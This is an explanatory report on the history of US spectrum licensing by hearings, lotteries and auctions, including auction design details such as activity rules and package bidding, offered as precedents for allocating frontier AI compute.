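# Spectrum Licensing, Public-Interest Duties and Auctions as Precedents for Allocating AI Compute

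## Radio licenses and AI computing capacity

Radio spectrum licensing is how a government decides who may transmit on which frequencies, where and on what terms. The United States has licensed private transmitters under a public-interest test since 1927. Officials have chosen among rival applicants by hearing, lottery and auction, and have written duties into the licenses. Some AI policy proposals would have governments control the largest stocks of computing power in similar ways. The history of radio licensing is long enough to show how each selection method and each kind of duty worked in practice.

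### Spectrum and interference

Radio spectrum is the range of radio frequencies used to send signals. A frequency is the number of times a wave oscillates per second, measured in hertz; a megahertz is a million hertz. Broadcasting, mobile phones, radar, satellites, and ship and aircraft radio all depend on spectrum. Demand for it rises as more devices go wireless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026).

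A radio receiver tunes to a narrow range of frequencies and recovers a message from the signals it picks up there. If two transmitters of similar strength use the same frequency in the same town, the antenna picks up both waves added together, and a simple receiver cannot separate them. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, explains that when two parties transmit in the same area and band, the quality of the information drops for both. A signal that spills over from a nearby frequency can do similar damage.

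This damage is called interference. The FCC (the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses non-federal use of spectrum) defines it, in the eCFR's *Terms and definitions*, as any degraded performance, misinterpretation or lost information that unwanted energy causes at the receiver. It is "harmful interference" if it endangers a safety or navigation service, or seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts a service that is operating lawfully. Regulators therefore tolerate some interference and have to decide how much.

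Regulators can prevent interference between stations by separating their frequencies, locations or hours of operation, or by limiting their power. Unlike oil or timber, spectrum is not used up, and a frequency is fully available again once a station stops transmitting. Its value is lost when too many stations crowd a frequency or when the frequency sits unused.

### The Acts of 1927 and 1934

Congress at first only required radio operators to register their transmitters with the Department of Commerce. Under the Radio Act of 1912, the department could not control their frequencies, hours or power, according to *Who Regulates the Spectrum* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's own use of spectrum. This mattered little until broadcasting took off in the 1920s. Time's *Radio* describes sets across the country squeaking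 and squawking as hundreds of stations used one frequency. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called an industry conference and set aside a band for broadcasting. Stations soon filled it, and the department stopped issuing licenses.

In 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover had no authority to assign wavelengths to individual stations. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) reported that from July 1926 it was clear that the department could neither withhold a license nor regulate power or hours. Congress passed a stopgap in December. According to an early printing of the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, it limited broadcasting licenses to ninety days and required every applicant to waive any claim to a wavelength based on earlier use.

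The permanent law, the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, followed on February 23, 1927. It asserted federal control over all channels of interstate and foreign radio transmission and provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods under federal license. It also kept the waiver. A new five-member Federal Radio Commission would classify stations, assign their frequencies, and set their power and hours. No more than three members could belong to one party, and none could have a financial interest in making or selling radio equipment or in operating stations. Congress at first intended most of the commission's work to return to the Secretary of Commerce after a year, but it extended the commission's powers twice, and in December 1929 it let the commission keep them until further legislation.

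The commission had to decide whether granting a license would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", a phrase Congress did not define. If it could not make that finding from the written application, it had to give the applicant a hearing. Congress also told the commission to distribute licenses, frequencies, hours and power so as to give the states and communities "fair, efficient, and equitable radio service".

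Seven years later, the U.S. Congress replaced the radio commission with the FCC in *The Communications Act of 1934*, which put wire and radio communication under one agency. The Act kept the basic prohibition in section 301, which forbids anyone to transmit by radio without a license under the Act and which the FCC quotes in training slides for the United States Telecommunications Training Institute (USTTI, 2022). It also kept the public-interest test. Section 307, in the current text of the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, repeats the 1927 sentence almost word for word, and section 309, which OpenJurist reproduces, has the FCC determine whether a grant will serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The order of the nouns and the choice between "and" and "or" vary, but lawyers treat these as one public-interest standard.

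The public-interest standard remained in place as the FCC's methods of applying it changed. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress authorized auctions in 1993, it barred the FCC from basing a public-interest finding solely or predominantly on expected auction revenue.

### What a license permits

A radio license permits its holder to operate a particular kind of station within limits. It typically fixes the band, area, power and permitted use, and often runs for ten years, according to the American Action Forum. For broadcast licenses, Congress set a maximum term of three years in 1927, raised it in 1981 to five years for television and seven for radio, and in 1996 raised it to eight years for both. When a license's term ends, the holder must apply for renewal, and under the U.S. Code the FCC may grant it only if it finds that renewal would serve the public interest.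 The FCC may also exempt some radio users, such as citizens band operators, from individual licensing by rule.

Thomas Hazlett, an economist and a critic of the old system, writes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (1995) that a license is a use permit, not a right to spectrum. The holder of a television license, for example, cannot shut down the station and offer mobile telephone service on the same frequencies. But because the permit is exclusive, Hazlett thinks it conveys something close to a spectrum right in practice. Someone who buys a license therefore pays for exclusive use of the frequencies but is bound by the same limits as the seller.

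The FCC sets limits on how frequencies may be used before it chooses license holders. Jonathan Blake, a communications lawyer, describes the steps in *FCC Licensing* (1994). The first is band allocation, in which the FCC decides what a block of frequencies may be used for, such as television or taxi dispatch. In some services, above all broadcasting, it then makes an allotment, which places a channel in a particular locality. For example, after allocating about 400 megahertz to television nationwide, the FCC had to decide whether Channel 9 would go to Baltimore, Washington or Richmond. The last step is assignment, in which the FCC decides which applicant gets the license.

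Hearings, lotteries and auctions are all methods of assigning licenses. Blake stresses this because an FCC official opened the first auction by announcing that users would now decide for themselves what to do with spectrum. Auctions alone did not give users that freedom, but the FCC has given license holders some of it by defining permitted uses more and more broadly.

### How the United States has assigned licenses

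Hazlett dates the successive methods up to the mid-1990s, and later FCC actions extend the line.

| Starting date | Method | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Open access, with registration | Private transmitters generally |
| About 1920 | Priority in use: the first station on a frequency kept it | Early broadcasting |
| 1927 | Comparative hearings: officials weighed rival applicants on stated criteria | All licensed services at first; broadcasting into the 1990s |
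| 1984 | Lotteries | Cellular telephone and most other nonbroadcast services |
| July 1994 | Auctions | Most nonbroadcast services; commercial broadcasting from 1999 |
| April 2015 | Tiered sharing: users with different priority share a band | The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) |

Accounts differ on when license lotteries began. Congress authorized them in 1981, and Penn State's *FCC Spectrum Auction Data* dates their start to 1982. Hazlett dates their first use to 1984, after the FCC had assigned cellular licenses in the 30 largest markets by hearing.

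The FCC's first spectrum auction ran from July 25 to July 29, 1994. It sold ten nationwide licenses for narrowband personal communications services, a family of paging and messaging services, for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding, according to the agency's *Completed Spectrum Auctions*. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, by the FCC economists Kwerel and Strack (2001), lists the exemptions from auction: public safety radio, digital television for existing broadcasters, noncommercial and public broadcasting, and international satellite service. The auction authority also excluded license renewals.

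Congress has always granted that authority for a fixed period. It lapsed on March 9, 2023, when members could not agree on an extension. For more than two years the FCC had no general power to auction new spectrum, though companies kept buying licenses from one another. The Congressional Research Service reports that a law of July 4, 2025 restored the authority through September 2034 and directed the FCC to auction 800 megahertz for commercial wireless service.

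Tiered sharing supplemented these methods. On April 17, 2015, the FCC opened 150 megahertz to a three-tier scheme in which federal and commercial operators use the same frequencies (FCC 2015).

### Frontier compute

Frontier compute is the large stock of advanced chips, along with the data centers and electricity needed to run them, that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. The chips are mostly graphics processors and similar designs that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A data center houses thousands of them, cools them and links them so that they can work together on one job.

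An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, software works through large amounts of data or practice tasks and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. Running the trained model to answer a request or carry out a task is called inference. A training run occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months and then ends. Each use of a model takes far less computing, but a popular model handles requests continuously while it is in service, and the total can exceed the computing used in training. Many chips can do either job, so a regulator cannot tell from the chips' location which job they are doing.

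The usual unit for computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP counts a total amount of work. FLOP per second measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that each chip in a data center can perform 10^15 operations per second, that a company runs 20,000 of them for 90 days, and that the software keeps them at 40 percent of full speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run performs

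20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A training run that takes 90 days would take 180 days with half as many chips, but the total number of operations would be the same. A limit on the number of chips a company may hold therefore differs from a limit on the operations in one training run, and a company could comply with either while exceeding the other.

Some proposals would cap this capacity, license those who hold or use a great deal of it, or ration it by permit or sale.

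### Questions for any licensing scheme

Anyone drafting a licensing scheme for AI compute has to decide who gets a license. In 1927 Congress required radio applicants to state their citizenship, character, finances and technical qualifications, but it gave the Federal Radio Commission no rule for choosing between two qualified applicants. Regulators chose first by hearings, then by lotteries and later by auctions. Tiered sharing reduces the need to pick a single winner.

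Congress directed the radio commission to refuse a license to anyone a federal court had found guilty of monopolizing radio communication, but it did not limit how many licenses one company could hold. Later regulators tried spectrum caps, which limit one firm's holdings in an area, and gave smaller bidders special help. To cap compute, regulators would first have to choose a unit, and caps measured in chips, megawatts or FLOP would each restrict different companies.

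Radio licenses have also come with conditions, including deadlines for building networks, obligations to let others connect, and duties about what broadcasters aired. Courts and regulators defended the broadcasting duties partly by arguing that frequencies were scarce. Conditions on AI capacity might cover safety testing or access for researchers, and someone would have to be able to tell whether the holder was meeting them.

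The remaining questions arise after the grant. When a term expires, the regulator must decide whether the current holder gets an advantage over newcomers. If the holder wants to sell, the regulator must decide how much control to keep over the transfer; the 1927 Act required the commission's written consent for any transfer. If the holder breaks the terms, the regulator needs a penalty that officials are willing to use. The radio commission could revoke a license for false statements in an application, for failure to operate substantially as the license set out, or for breach of the Act or the commission's rules.

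## Choosing licensees by hearing or by lottery

Ranking rival applicants by merit is an appealing way for a government to give away a valuable license. American regulators did this in comparative hearings for more than half a century, leaving a long record of how the hearings worked in practice.

### How a comparative hearing worked

The FCC held a comparative hearing only when applications were "mutually exclusive", meaning that granting one ruled out granting the other, usually because the two stations would interfere. It granted other licenses first come, first served, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?* (1997), a study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office.

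The Supreme Court made these hearings compulsory in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. FCC* (1945). Fetzer Broadcasting had applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Before the FCC acted, Ashbacker, which ran a station in nearby Muskegon, applied to move to the same frequency. The FCC granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and offered Ashbacker a separate hearing, where it would have had little to argue for because Fetzer already held the frequency. The Court ruled that the FCC had denied Ashbacker the hearing Congress had promised it. From then on, anyone who filed a genuine rival application in time could force the FCC to compare the conflicting applications before granting any of them.

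A case began when the FCC accepted an application and set a deadline for rivals. Its staff checked each applicant's citizenship, finances and engineering plan. If more than one applicant passed, the FCC ordered a hearing and listed the issues in dispute. The applicants went before an administrative law judge, an agency official who runs a proceeding much like a trial without a jury. Lawyers exchanged documents and questioned the opposing owners under oath, and other interested parties could give evidence for or against an applicant. The judge wrote an initial decision that named a winner. The losers could appeal to the FCC's Review Board, then the commissioners, and then the federal court of appeals in Washington, which could send the case back. Blake writes that the whole process often took more than a decade.

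Until 1965, the FCC developed its criteria for broadcast hearings case by case. That year it set them out in a policy statement with two aims: the best practicable service to the public and the widest spread of control over the mass media.

| Criterion in the 1965 statement | What the FCC looked for |
|---|---|
| Diversification of control | Owners with few or no other newspapers and stations |
| Participation by owners | Owners who would work full time at the station, with extra credit for local residence and broadcasting experience |
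| Proposed programs | Substantial differences between the applicants' plans |
| Past broadcast record | An unusually good or unusually poor record at other stations |
| Efficient use of the frequency | A signal that would reach more people or poorly served places |
| Character | Misconduct that cast doubt on the applicant |

The statement gave no numerical weights. A judge might give one applicant a moderate preference for its owners' participation and another a slight preference for coverage, and would then have to decide which preference counted for more.

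### The end of the owner-manager preference

Many serious applicants owned no other media and had clean records, so the second criterion often decided the case. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998) explains that this criterion rested on the theory that a station would serve its audience better the more its owners took part in daily management. Applicants learned to organize their companies to satisfy it. A company could give all the votes to one person who promised to run the station, while the investors who put up most of the money stayed passive and were not counted under the criterion.

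Susan Bechtel applied for an FM station in Delaware without promising to manage it herself, and lost. She went to court to challenge the FCC's preference for applicants who promised to run their own stations. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), the appeals court in Washington held that continuing to apply the preference was "arbitrary and capricious, and therefore unlawful". After 28 years, the FCC had no evidence that stations run by their owners served the public better. Winners also had to keep their promised arrangements for only a year, and could then sell the station to an absentee owner.

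The FCC then froze every comparative case, including renewals. It had not found a replacement by August 1997, when Congress required auctions for commercial broadcast licenses and ended the FCC's power to hold lotteries, except for noncommercial stations. The FCC chose to use auctions to decide the frozen applications for new stations too.

*Bechtel* struck down one criterion without rejecting comparison in principle, but the court's objection applies to any merit process. A regulator that prefers applicants with a certain trait must be able to show that the trait leads to better service, which requires checking how the winners perform.

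### Arguments for choosing on merit

Supporters of hearings argue that bids and lottery draws do not reflect everything the public wants from a license holder. In a town with one newspaper, residents gain a second source of news if the television license goes to someone other than the newspaper's owner. In a hearing, regulators can choose that applicant even if the newspaper's owner would pay more. They can also reject an applicant with a record of fraud, or favor one who knows the town.

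Hazlett describes a broader argument, which he calls the public trustee theory. Its supporters hold that a regulator can demand public service in return for free licenses but would lose that control by selling them. Zlotlow (2004), in *Broadcast License Auctions and the Demise of Public Interest Regulation*, makes a legal version of the argument. Zlotlow contends that the FCC can enforce duties on broadcasters only if it can credibly threaten to revoke their licenses, and that an auctioned license would be the buyer's property, so the government would owe compensation for taking it away.

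Kwerel and Strack answer that a license can carry the same terms whether its holder won it at a hearing, in a lottery or at auction. A regulator can also exclude applicants of bad character and limit one owner's holdings before any auction begins. Hazlett adds that research from the 1970s found that hearings did not produce the programs regulators said they wanted. The economist Harvey Levin, for example, found that FCC licensing policies seemed to support broadcasters' profits and did little to channel them into diverse or high-quality programs. These findings concern the licensing system as a whole, including the small number of stations it allowed, so they cannot show how much of the failure hearings caused.

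### Vague criteria and political favor

Zlotlow imagines two applicants for a radio station, one offering classic rock and the other classical music. The FCC could survey the town and license the more popular format, or it could decide that the town needed more variety. Either choice would fit the public-interest standard, and Congress had given the agency no way to tell which was correct. A commissioner who preferred one applicant for other reasons could nearly always write a respectable opinion in that applicant's favor.

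Zlotlow reports that no newspaper that supported Adlai Stevenson, the 1952 Democratic presidential candidate, won a television license in a contested FCC hearing. This may reflect political favoritism, but most American newspapers endorsed Eisenhower that year, so few Stevenson papers can have been competing for licenses.

The case of Channel 10 in Miami is better documented. Four companies applied for it, and the hearing examiner, as administrative law judges were then known, recommended one owned by a local radio broadcaster. In February 1957 the commissioners overruled the examiner and gave the channel to a subsidiary of National Airlines. The next year, a House subcommittee found that Commissioner Richard Mack, who had voted for the subsidiary, had received money and business interests from a Miami lawyer who was lobbying him on its behalf. Mack resigned in March 1958. The FCC reopened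 the case and in 1960 took the channel away from the airline and gave it to L. B. Wilson, Inc., the only applicant it had not disqualified over private approaches to commissioners. The new station went on the air in November 1961, more than four years after the original award.

The formal hearing did not prevent the corruption, because Mack's dealings took place outside the hearing room. But it left a public record and a recommendation that the commissioners had to justify rejecting. Investigators would have had less evidence if the commissioners had chosen in private.

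### Cellular telephones overwhelm the hearings

In the early 1980s the FCC had to license two cellular telephone systems in each of 734 local markets. In each market, one license was for a company that already ran a wired telephone network there and the other for a newcomer. According to Reily Gregson's trade-press history, *Cellular licenses*, William Adler, the FCC official in charge, designed a simplified hearing without live testimony or the exchange of evidence between the parties. The FCC would compare the written applications on a few points, chiefly how much of the market each system would cover.

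Applicants responded with enormous files. One company that applied in all 30 of the largest markets submitted 240 cartons of binders, and the applications were heavy enough to break shelves at the FCC. By some estimates, each applicant spent several hundred thousand dollars. A lawyer for McCaw Cellular, one of the applicants, recalled that nobody knew which factor would be decisive, so the company's engineers designed systems that covered the whole area. Rivals reasoned similarly, and people in the industry told of markets where the outcome was decided by a single cell site, the antenna station that serves one small area. Some cases stayed in litigation into the 1990s.

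Kwerel and Strack point out that spending on lawyers and binders is wasteful because it raises one applicant's chance of winning only by lowering another's, and does nothing for telephone users. Auction payments, by contrast, go to the government, which can spend the money or lower taxes.

### The cellular lotteries

The federal judge Harold Leventhal had observed that a lottery might work as well as a hearing when the best two or three applicants hardly differed. Blake writes that many members of Congress who voted for lotteries had this kind of tie-breaking in mind. The FCC instead drew from the whole pool of applicants and checked only whether the winner was minimally qualified.

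In May 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for every cellular market beyond the 30 largest. In some of them, companies had already prepared applications for a hearing. One objected in Fresno, California, but Judge Bork (1987), writing for the appeals court in Washington, upheld the change. Gregson gives the number of applications in each round:

| Markets, ranked by size | Method applicants expected when they filed | Applications |
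|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearing | Nearly 200 |
| 31–60 | Hearing | More than 350 |
| 61–90 | Hearing | More than 550 |
| 91–120 | Lottery | More than 5,100 |
| Final metropolitan round, 1986 | Lottery | More than 37,000 |

Interest in licenses was already growing when they were awarded by hearing. Between the third and fourth rounds, applications rose about ninefold, although the number of markets was the same and the markets were smaller. The main change was that a weak application now had the same chance as a strong one in a lottery.

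Lotteries drew so many applications because a chance at a license was worth more than the cost of applying. If a license is worth $1 million and an application costs $2,000, each of 100 applicants has a one percent chance of winning, worth $10,000, so more people have reason to enter. Entry stops being worthwhile at 500 applicants, when their combined spending equals the value of the license. The FCC received nearly 400,000 cellular applications and assigned 1,408 licenses by lottery, an average of more than 280 applications per license. Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or roughly $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

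The FCC had tried to limit the lotteries to serious applicants. It allowed one entry per person in each market and required applicants to show that they could finance and build a telephone system. Firms known as application mills met the requirement by copying the same engineering and financial papers for thousands of customers. Applicants also formed coalitions in which the winner kept a majority share and hundreds of others took small stakes. After the FCC banned these partial settlements, customers of one firm, The Cellular Corp., signed "risk sharing" agreements. An administrative law judge dismissed a group of their rural applications as part of "a massive scam", but the FCC later granted 19 of them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*.

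Lottery winners included a plumber, an accountant and a welder who had no intention of building a telephone system. They sold their licenses to companies that did, and Bazelon and colleagues put some of the windfalls at tens of millions of dollars. Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman, told a senator in May 1985 that many applicants had treated the lottery as a sweepstakes, and asked Congress for the power to hold auctions.

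Disputes over the rules slowed the lotteries. At one point they held up a third of the rural cellular licenses, according to Blake. By 1991 the FCC had held a lottery for every market and most winners had their licenses, but some rural markets remained unresolved because the FCC had disqualified the winner. Gregson (2001), in *Lawsuit seeks $148M from FCC for reneging on lottery procedures*, reports a class action over seven of these licenses. The FCC had never held new lotteries for them, and three eventually went to the original winners after Congress intervened.

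The lotteries took politics out of the choice, as Hazlett acknowledges, and resale moved many licenses to companies that wanted to run networks. But resale was slow because a company assembling a regional network had to negotiate with many separate winners, and Kwerel and Strack note that any of them could hold out for a higher price. Meanwhile, the wired telephone companies, which usually had no rival for their licenses or settled quickly, began service first in most cities.

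### The FCC's comparison of speed

In October 1997 the FCC reported to Congress on how long each method took from application to award. Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report* gives averages of 720 days for comparative hearings, 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions. GAO, the audit office of Congress, later agreed that auctions were quicker, cheaper and more transparent than hearings or lotteries.

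The averages count from when applicants file, so they leave out the time the FCC spends writing rules. The FCC (1999) repeated them to Congress two years later and stated in a footnote that an auction normally takes a year and a half to two years from the first proposal of rules to the deposit of the money. Hearings and lotteries also needed rules, so the footnote does not change the ranking, but a government that has no rules in place should expect an auction to take longer than 233 days.

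The average for hearings is also much shorter than the decade that Blake describes for many contested cases. It is close to the figure Bazelon and colleagues give for the 30 largest cellular markets, a little over two years, but the FCC had simplified those hearings. The average for lotteries covers only the time until the award, although a speculator who won still had to find a buyer before anyone built a network. The FCC was also asking Congress for wider auction powers in the same report, so it had a strong incentive to present auctions favorably. No one can check the comparison against costs, because no reliable estimate exists of what the FCC spent on assigning licenses before 1994.

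### Sweden's 3G beauty contest

Several European governments awarded third-generation (3G) mobile licenses on merit around 2000, in selections the industry called beauty contests. Sweden's regulator, PTS, charged only a nominal fee for its four licenses and received ten applications. It first eliminated applicants whose finances or plans it found inadequate, then ranked the rest by how much of the country they promised to cover and how soon. In December 2000 it chose Europolitan, HI3G, Orange and Tele2. PTS had eliminated Telia, the former state monopoly and the country's largest mobile operator, at the first stage because it doubted Telia's technical plan.

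The winners had promised to reach 8.86 million people, or 99.98 percent of the population, by the end of 2003, but none met the deadline. Orange asked for easier terms, PTS refused, and Orange left Sweden without launching a 3G service. The other winners shared much of their construction, and Telia returned to the market through a joint network with Tele2.

The operators blamed slow planning permission for masts, and investors had turned against telecommunications companies after 2000. Both explanations are partly convincing, and coverage kept growing after the deadline. But the contest also encouraged excessive promises. An applicant that offered to cover 90 percent of the population by 2003 would have lost to one that offered to cover nearly everyone, and PTS had no way to know in 2000 which offer was realistic. American cellular applicants had submitted maps showing coverage everywhere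 for the same reason.

### Signs that a merit process is failing

An early sign that applicants have become too close to rank is that their applications look alike. Blake describes how applicants for broadcast licenses tailored themselves to the FCC's published criteria until all of them scored well, and officials had to look for smaller and smaller differences. One applicant gained an advantage by promising more restrooms than its rival. A regulator can test for this problem by giving the same files to two panels that do not confer. If the panels often choose different winners, the finalists are too close to rank, and a lottery among them would be just as fair and much cheaper.

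Quick changes of ownership also suggest that some applications were shams. The FCC gave credit in hearings to applicants with minority owners, and many of them won. Blake reports that ownership often changed soon afterward, so the policy did little for minority ownership in the long run. In 1993 the FCC proposed requiring hearing winners to operate their stations longer before selling them. This might have discouraged some sham applications, but the FCC would still have needed to check whether the people named in the application were actually running the station.

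The FCC urged cellular applicants to settle privately almost as soon as it saw how many there were. Settlements save time, but they let the applicants decide who gets the license, and they reward people who file only to be bought out. If applications multiply as the licenses become less valuable, many of the new applicants probably hope to be bought out or to resell the license.

The most serious sign is that nobody can say how earlier winners performed, which was a large part of why the FCC lost *Bechtel*.

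## Designing and running a spectrum auction

Regulators who auction a license decide what to sell and who may bid, and the highest bidder wins. They do not have to judge which applicant would serve the public best. Economists and lawyers proposed auctioning American radio licenses four decades before Congress allowed it.

### Herzel and Coase

In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that the FCC "lease channels for a stated period to the highest bidder". He argued that society benefits most when a resource goes to the producers who can pay most for it (Medema 2021, *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*). Herzel, who was not a follower of Chicago's free-market economists, had taken the idea from a book by Abba Lerner on how a socialist state could use prices, as Hazlett recounts.

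The economist Ronald Coase liked the proposal but at first doubted that it would work. In lectures in 1956, he pointed out that the use of one frequency affects what others can do on nearby frequencies. A high bid for a channel does not reflect the damage its buyer may cause to users of neighboring channels. Coase feared that this would force the government to keep owning all frequencies and renting them out.

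Coase had an answer by 1959 and illustrated it with a Victorian lawsuit. A doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner, whose machinery shook it, and a court ordered the confectioner to stop the machines. Coase supposed that moving the consulting room would cost the doctor $200 and that the ruling cost the confectioner $100. The confectioner would then offer at most $100 to restart the machines, and the doctor would refuse. If the court had ruled for the confectioner instead, the doctor would have offered up to $200 to stop the machines, and the confectioner would have accepted anything over $100. The machines stop in both cases, and the ruling affects only who pays. Coase reasoned that two radio stations could bargain over interference in the same way if the law defined their rights clearly and let them trade those rights.

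Besides an auction, Coase wanted holders to be able to resell, share and recombine their rights as circumstances changed, which FCC rules forbade. In his article on the FCC, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), he asked why a commission should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a film studio. He thought prices would work especially well for allocating frequencies among so many different uses.

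Coase also acknowledged that bargaining costs money, so some worthwhile trades never happen. When many factories pollute the air of many households, negotiation may be practically impossible, and the case for general regulation is stronger. He thought radio interference usually involved few enough parties for bargaining to work.

Regulators, broadcasters and academic specialists rejected Coase's proposal with hostility, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011). These critics told him that he did not understand radio and that nobody could define airwaves as property. New Zealand held the first license auctions in 1989.

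### Why Congress waited until 1993

Policymakers in Washington knew the idea of charging for licenses long before Coase wrote. The House passed a bill for license fees in 1932, and Congressman Henry Reuss introduced a bill to auction television licenses in 1958. The FCC imposed fees on its own in the 1970s, but the courts found that it lacked the authority and made it refund the money. From 1981, the FCC and the White House budget office asked for auctions almost every year.

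Coase thought that policymakers had never seriously considered prices. Hazlett finds this hard to believe after so many proposals and offers a political explanation. The Constitution restricts what officials can order a broadcaster to air, but a free license worth millions works like a bond that the holder might forfeit by displeasing those officials. Auctions would reduce this influence, as supporters of free licenses feared. Paging and mobile telephone companies carried little content that politicians wanted to influence, so resistance to auctions weakened as these businesses grew.

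The 1993 law fits this theory, since Congress kept over-the-air radio and television out of the auctions. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that broadcasters lobbied well and Congress needed money. Allard's *The New Spectrum Auction Law* describes how auctions passed as part of President Clinton's deficit-reduction package, which Congress narrowly approved.

The new section 309(j) of the Communications Act allowed auctions only for initial licenses with mutually exclusive applications, in services that subscribers pay for. It gave the FCC four aims:

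- rapid deployment of new services, including in rural areas, without administrative or judicial delay;
- competition and economic opportunity, by avoiding excessive concentration and spreading licenses among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups;
- recovery of part of the spectrum's value for the public, and no unjust enrichment;
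- efficient and intensive use of the spectrum.

These aims can conflict, since the bidder willing to pay most may be the dominant company. In its 1994 auction rules, the FCC presumed that licenses should go to whoever valued them most, subject to safeguards against concentration and warehousing. It reasoned that a company able to offer a better or cheaper service can afford to bid more. An association of small bidders objected that the law forbade maximizing revenue, and the FCC replied that revenue was not its goal. The presumption is weakest where a bidder expects to profit by keeping competitors out, because that expected profit also raises what it can pay.

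### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

In an auction with several rounds, bidders can watch one another's offers and correct their estimates of what a license is worth. If the FCC had instead taken one sealed bid for each license, a bidder would have had to guess what its rivals would offer, and the company with the best use for a license might have lost by guessing low. Sealed bids also worsen the winner's curse, the tendency for the bidder who most overestimates an item's value to win it.

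Selling the licenses one after another creates different problems. Suppose two nearly identical licenses for the same city are sold in turn. If the two companies that value them most both hold back on the first, hoping to get the second more cheaply, a third company wins the first. A company assembling a regional network, meanwhile, must bid on its first city without knowing what the neighboring cities will cost.

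Telephone companies hired economists to propose auction designs. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, working for Pacific Bell, and Preston McAfee, for PacTel, recommended opening all related licenses to rising bids at the same time. Barry Nalebuff and Jeremy Bulow, for Bell Atlantic, preferred to rely more on sequential sales, arguing that a simultaneous auction demanded too many decisions at once. The FCC chose the simultaneous design and planned about one round per business day to give bidders time to think.

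Before the auction, each bidder pays a deposit that determines how much spectrum it may bid on. This limit, called eligibility, is measured in MHz-pops. One MHz-pop is one megahertz of spectrum covering one person, so a 30-megahertz license for an area of 10 million people counts as 300 million MHz-pops. Milgrom and Wilson suggested a deposit of two cents per MHz-pop, which would require a company to deposit $6 million to bid on that license. A bidder can move its eligibility freely among the licenses it has applied for.

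Bidders would still prefer to wait, since nothing closes until the end and an early bid reveals their plans. Milgrom and Wilson's activity rule makes waiting costly. A bidder counts as active on a license if it already holds the high bid or makes a valid higher one. If it is active on too little, it permanently loses eligibility. The requirement rises in three stages, shown here for a bidder that starts with 600 million MHz-pops:

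| Stage | Share of eligibility on which it must be active | Minimum activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One-third | 200 million MHz-pops |
| 2 | Two-thirds | 400 million |
| 3 | All | 600 million |

If the bidder is active on only 150 million in the first stage, its eligibility falls to three times that amount, 450 million. The FCC allowed five automatic waivers so that a clerical error would not ruin a bidder.

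Each new bid must exceed the previous one by a minimum increment. The FCC preferred 5 percent or a fixed dollar amount, whichever was larger. Larger increments speed up the auction but make it harder for bidders to express small differences near the final price. Bidding closes on all licenses at once, when a full round passes without a new valid bid on any of them, so a company outbid in one city can still bid in another.

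Under a rule McAfee supplied, a bidder that withdraws a high bid owes the difference if the license later sells for less. For example, a company that withdraws a bid of $50 million owes $4 million if the license sells for $46 million. If it withdraws after the auction closes, it also owes 3 percent of the lower price, or $1.38 million.

### Bidding for licenses that are worth more together

Even with these rules, a bidder that needs several licenses can end up with only some of them. For example, three bidders might compete for two licenses, East and West. Bidder N wants a network covering both and values the pair at 100, but either license alone at 20. Bidder E wants only East, which it values at 30, and Bidder W wants only West, which it values at 85.

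While prices are low, N bids on both licenses. E drops out at 30, which leaves N with the high bid on East. If N stops bidding on West, it pays 30 for a license worth 20 to it and loses 10. If it wins West at 75, it pays 105 for a pair worth 100 and loses only 5. N therefore does better to keep bidding until West reaches 80, where winning and losing West both cost it 10. W is willing to go higher and takes West at about 80, leaving N with East and a loss of 10.

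Every step was rational for N, which did not know how much W would pay. The result is also inefficient, as the total value of each possible outcome shows:

| Winner of East | Winner of West | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| E | W | 30 + 85 = 115 |
| N | W | 20 + 85 = 105 |
| N | N | 100 |
| E | N | 30 + 20 = 50 |

Economists call this the exposure problem. It can also make bidders too cautious. If W valued West at only 60, the best outcome would be for N to win both licenses, since 100 exceeds 90. But if N feared winning East alone, it might refuse to pay more than 20 for East and lose the pair.

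Package bidding removes the risk by letting N make a single all-or-nothing offer for both licenses. N would offer at most 100. E and W can together offer up to 115, so their separate bids can add up to more than N's, for example 25 for East and 76 for West. E and W then get the licenses, which is the efficient result, and N pays nothing.

Package bidding works only if E and W bid high enough. Suppose that N offers 100 for the package, while E offers 15 and W offers 80 for their parts of it. E and W would each like the other to make up the difference, and if neither does, N wins even though E and W together value the licenses more. The FCC gave this free-rider problem as one reason for rejecting package bidding in 1994. It also cited complexity. With five licenses in each of six areas, bidders could form more than a billion packages, and no software existed to handle them on a large scale.

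Experiments at Caltech had found that package bidding produced more efficient results than the alternatives tested. The FCC doubted that these findings applied, partly because packages in the experiments seemed to lose all their extra value if one license was missing. It also expected the withdrawal rule and resale to limit a stranded bidder's loss to about one bid increment. In the example, N could withdraw from East and owe very little if E came back and paid nearly 30, but N would owe much more if E had already spent its money elsewhere.

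### What the auctions raised

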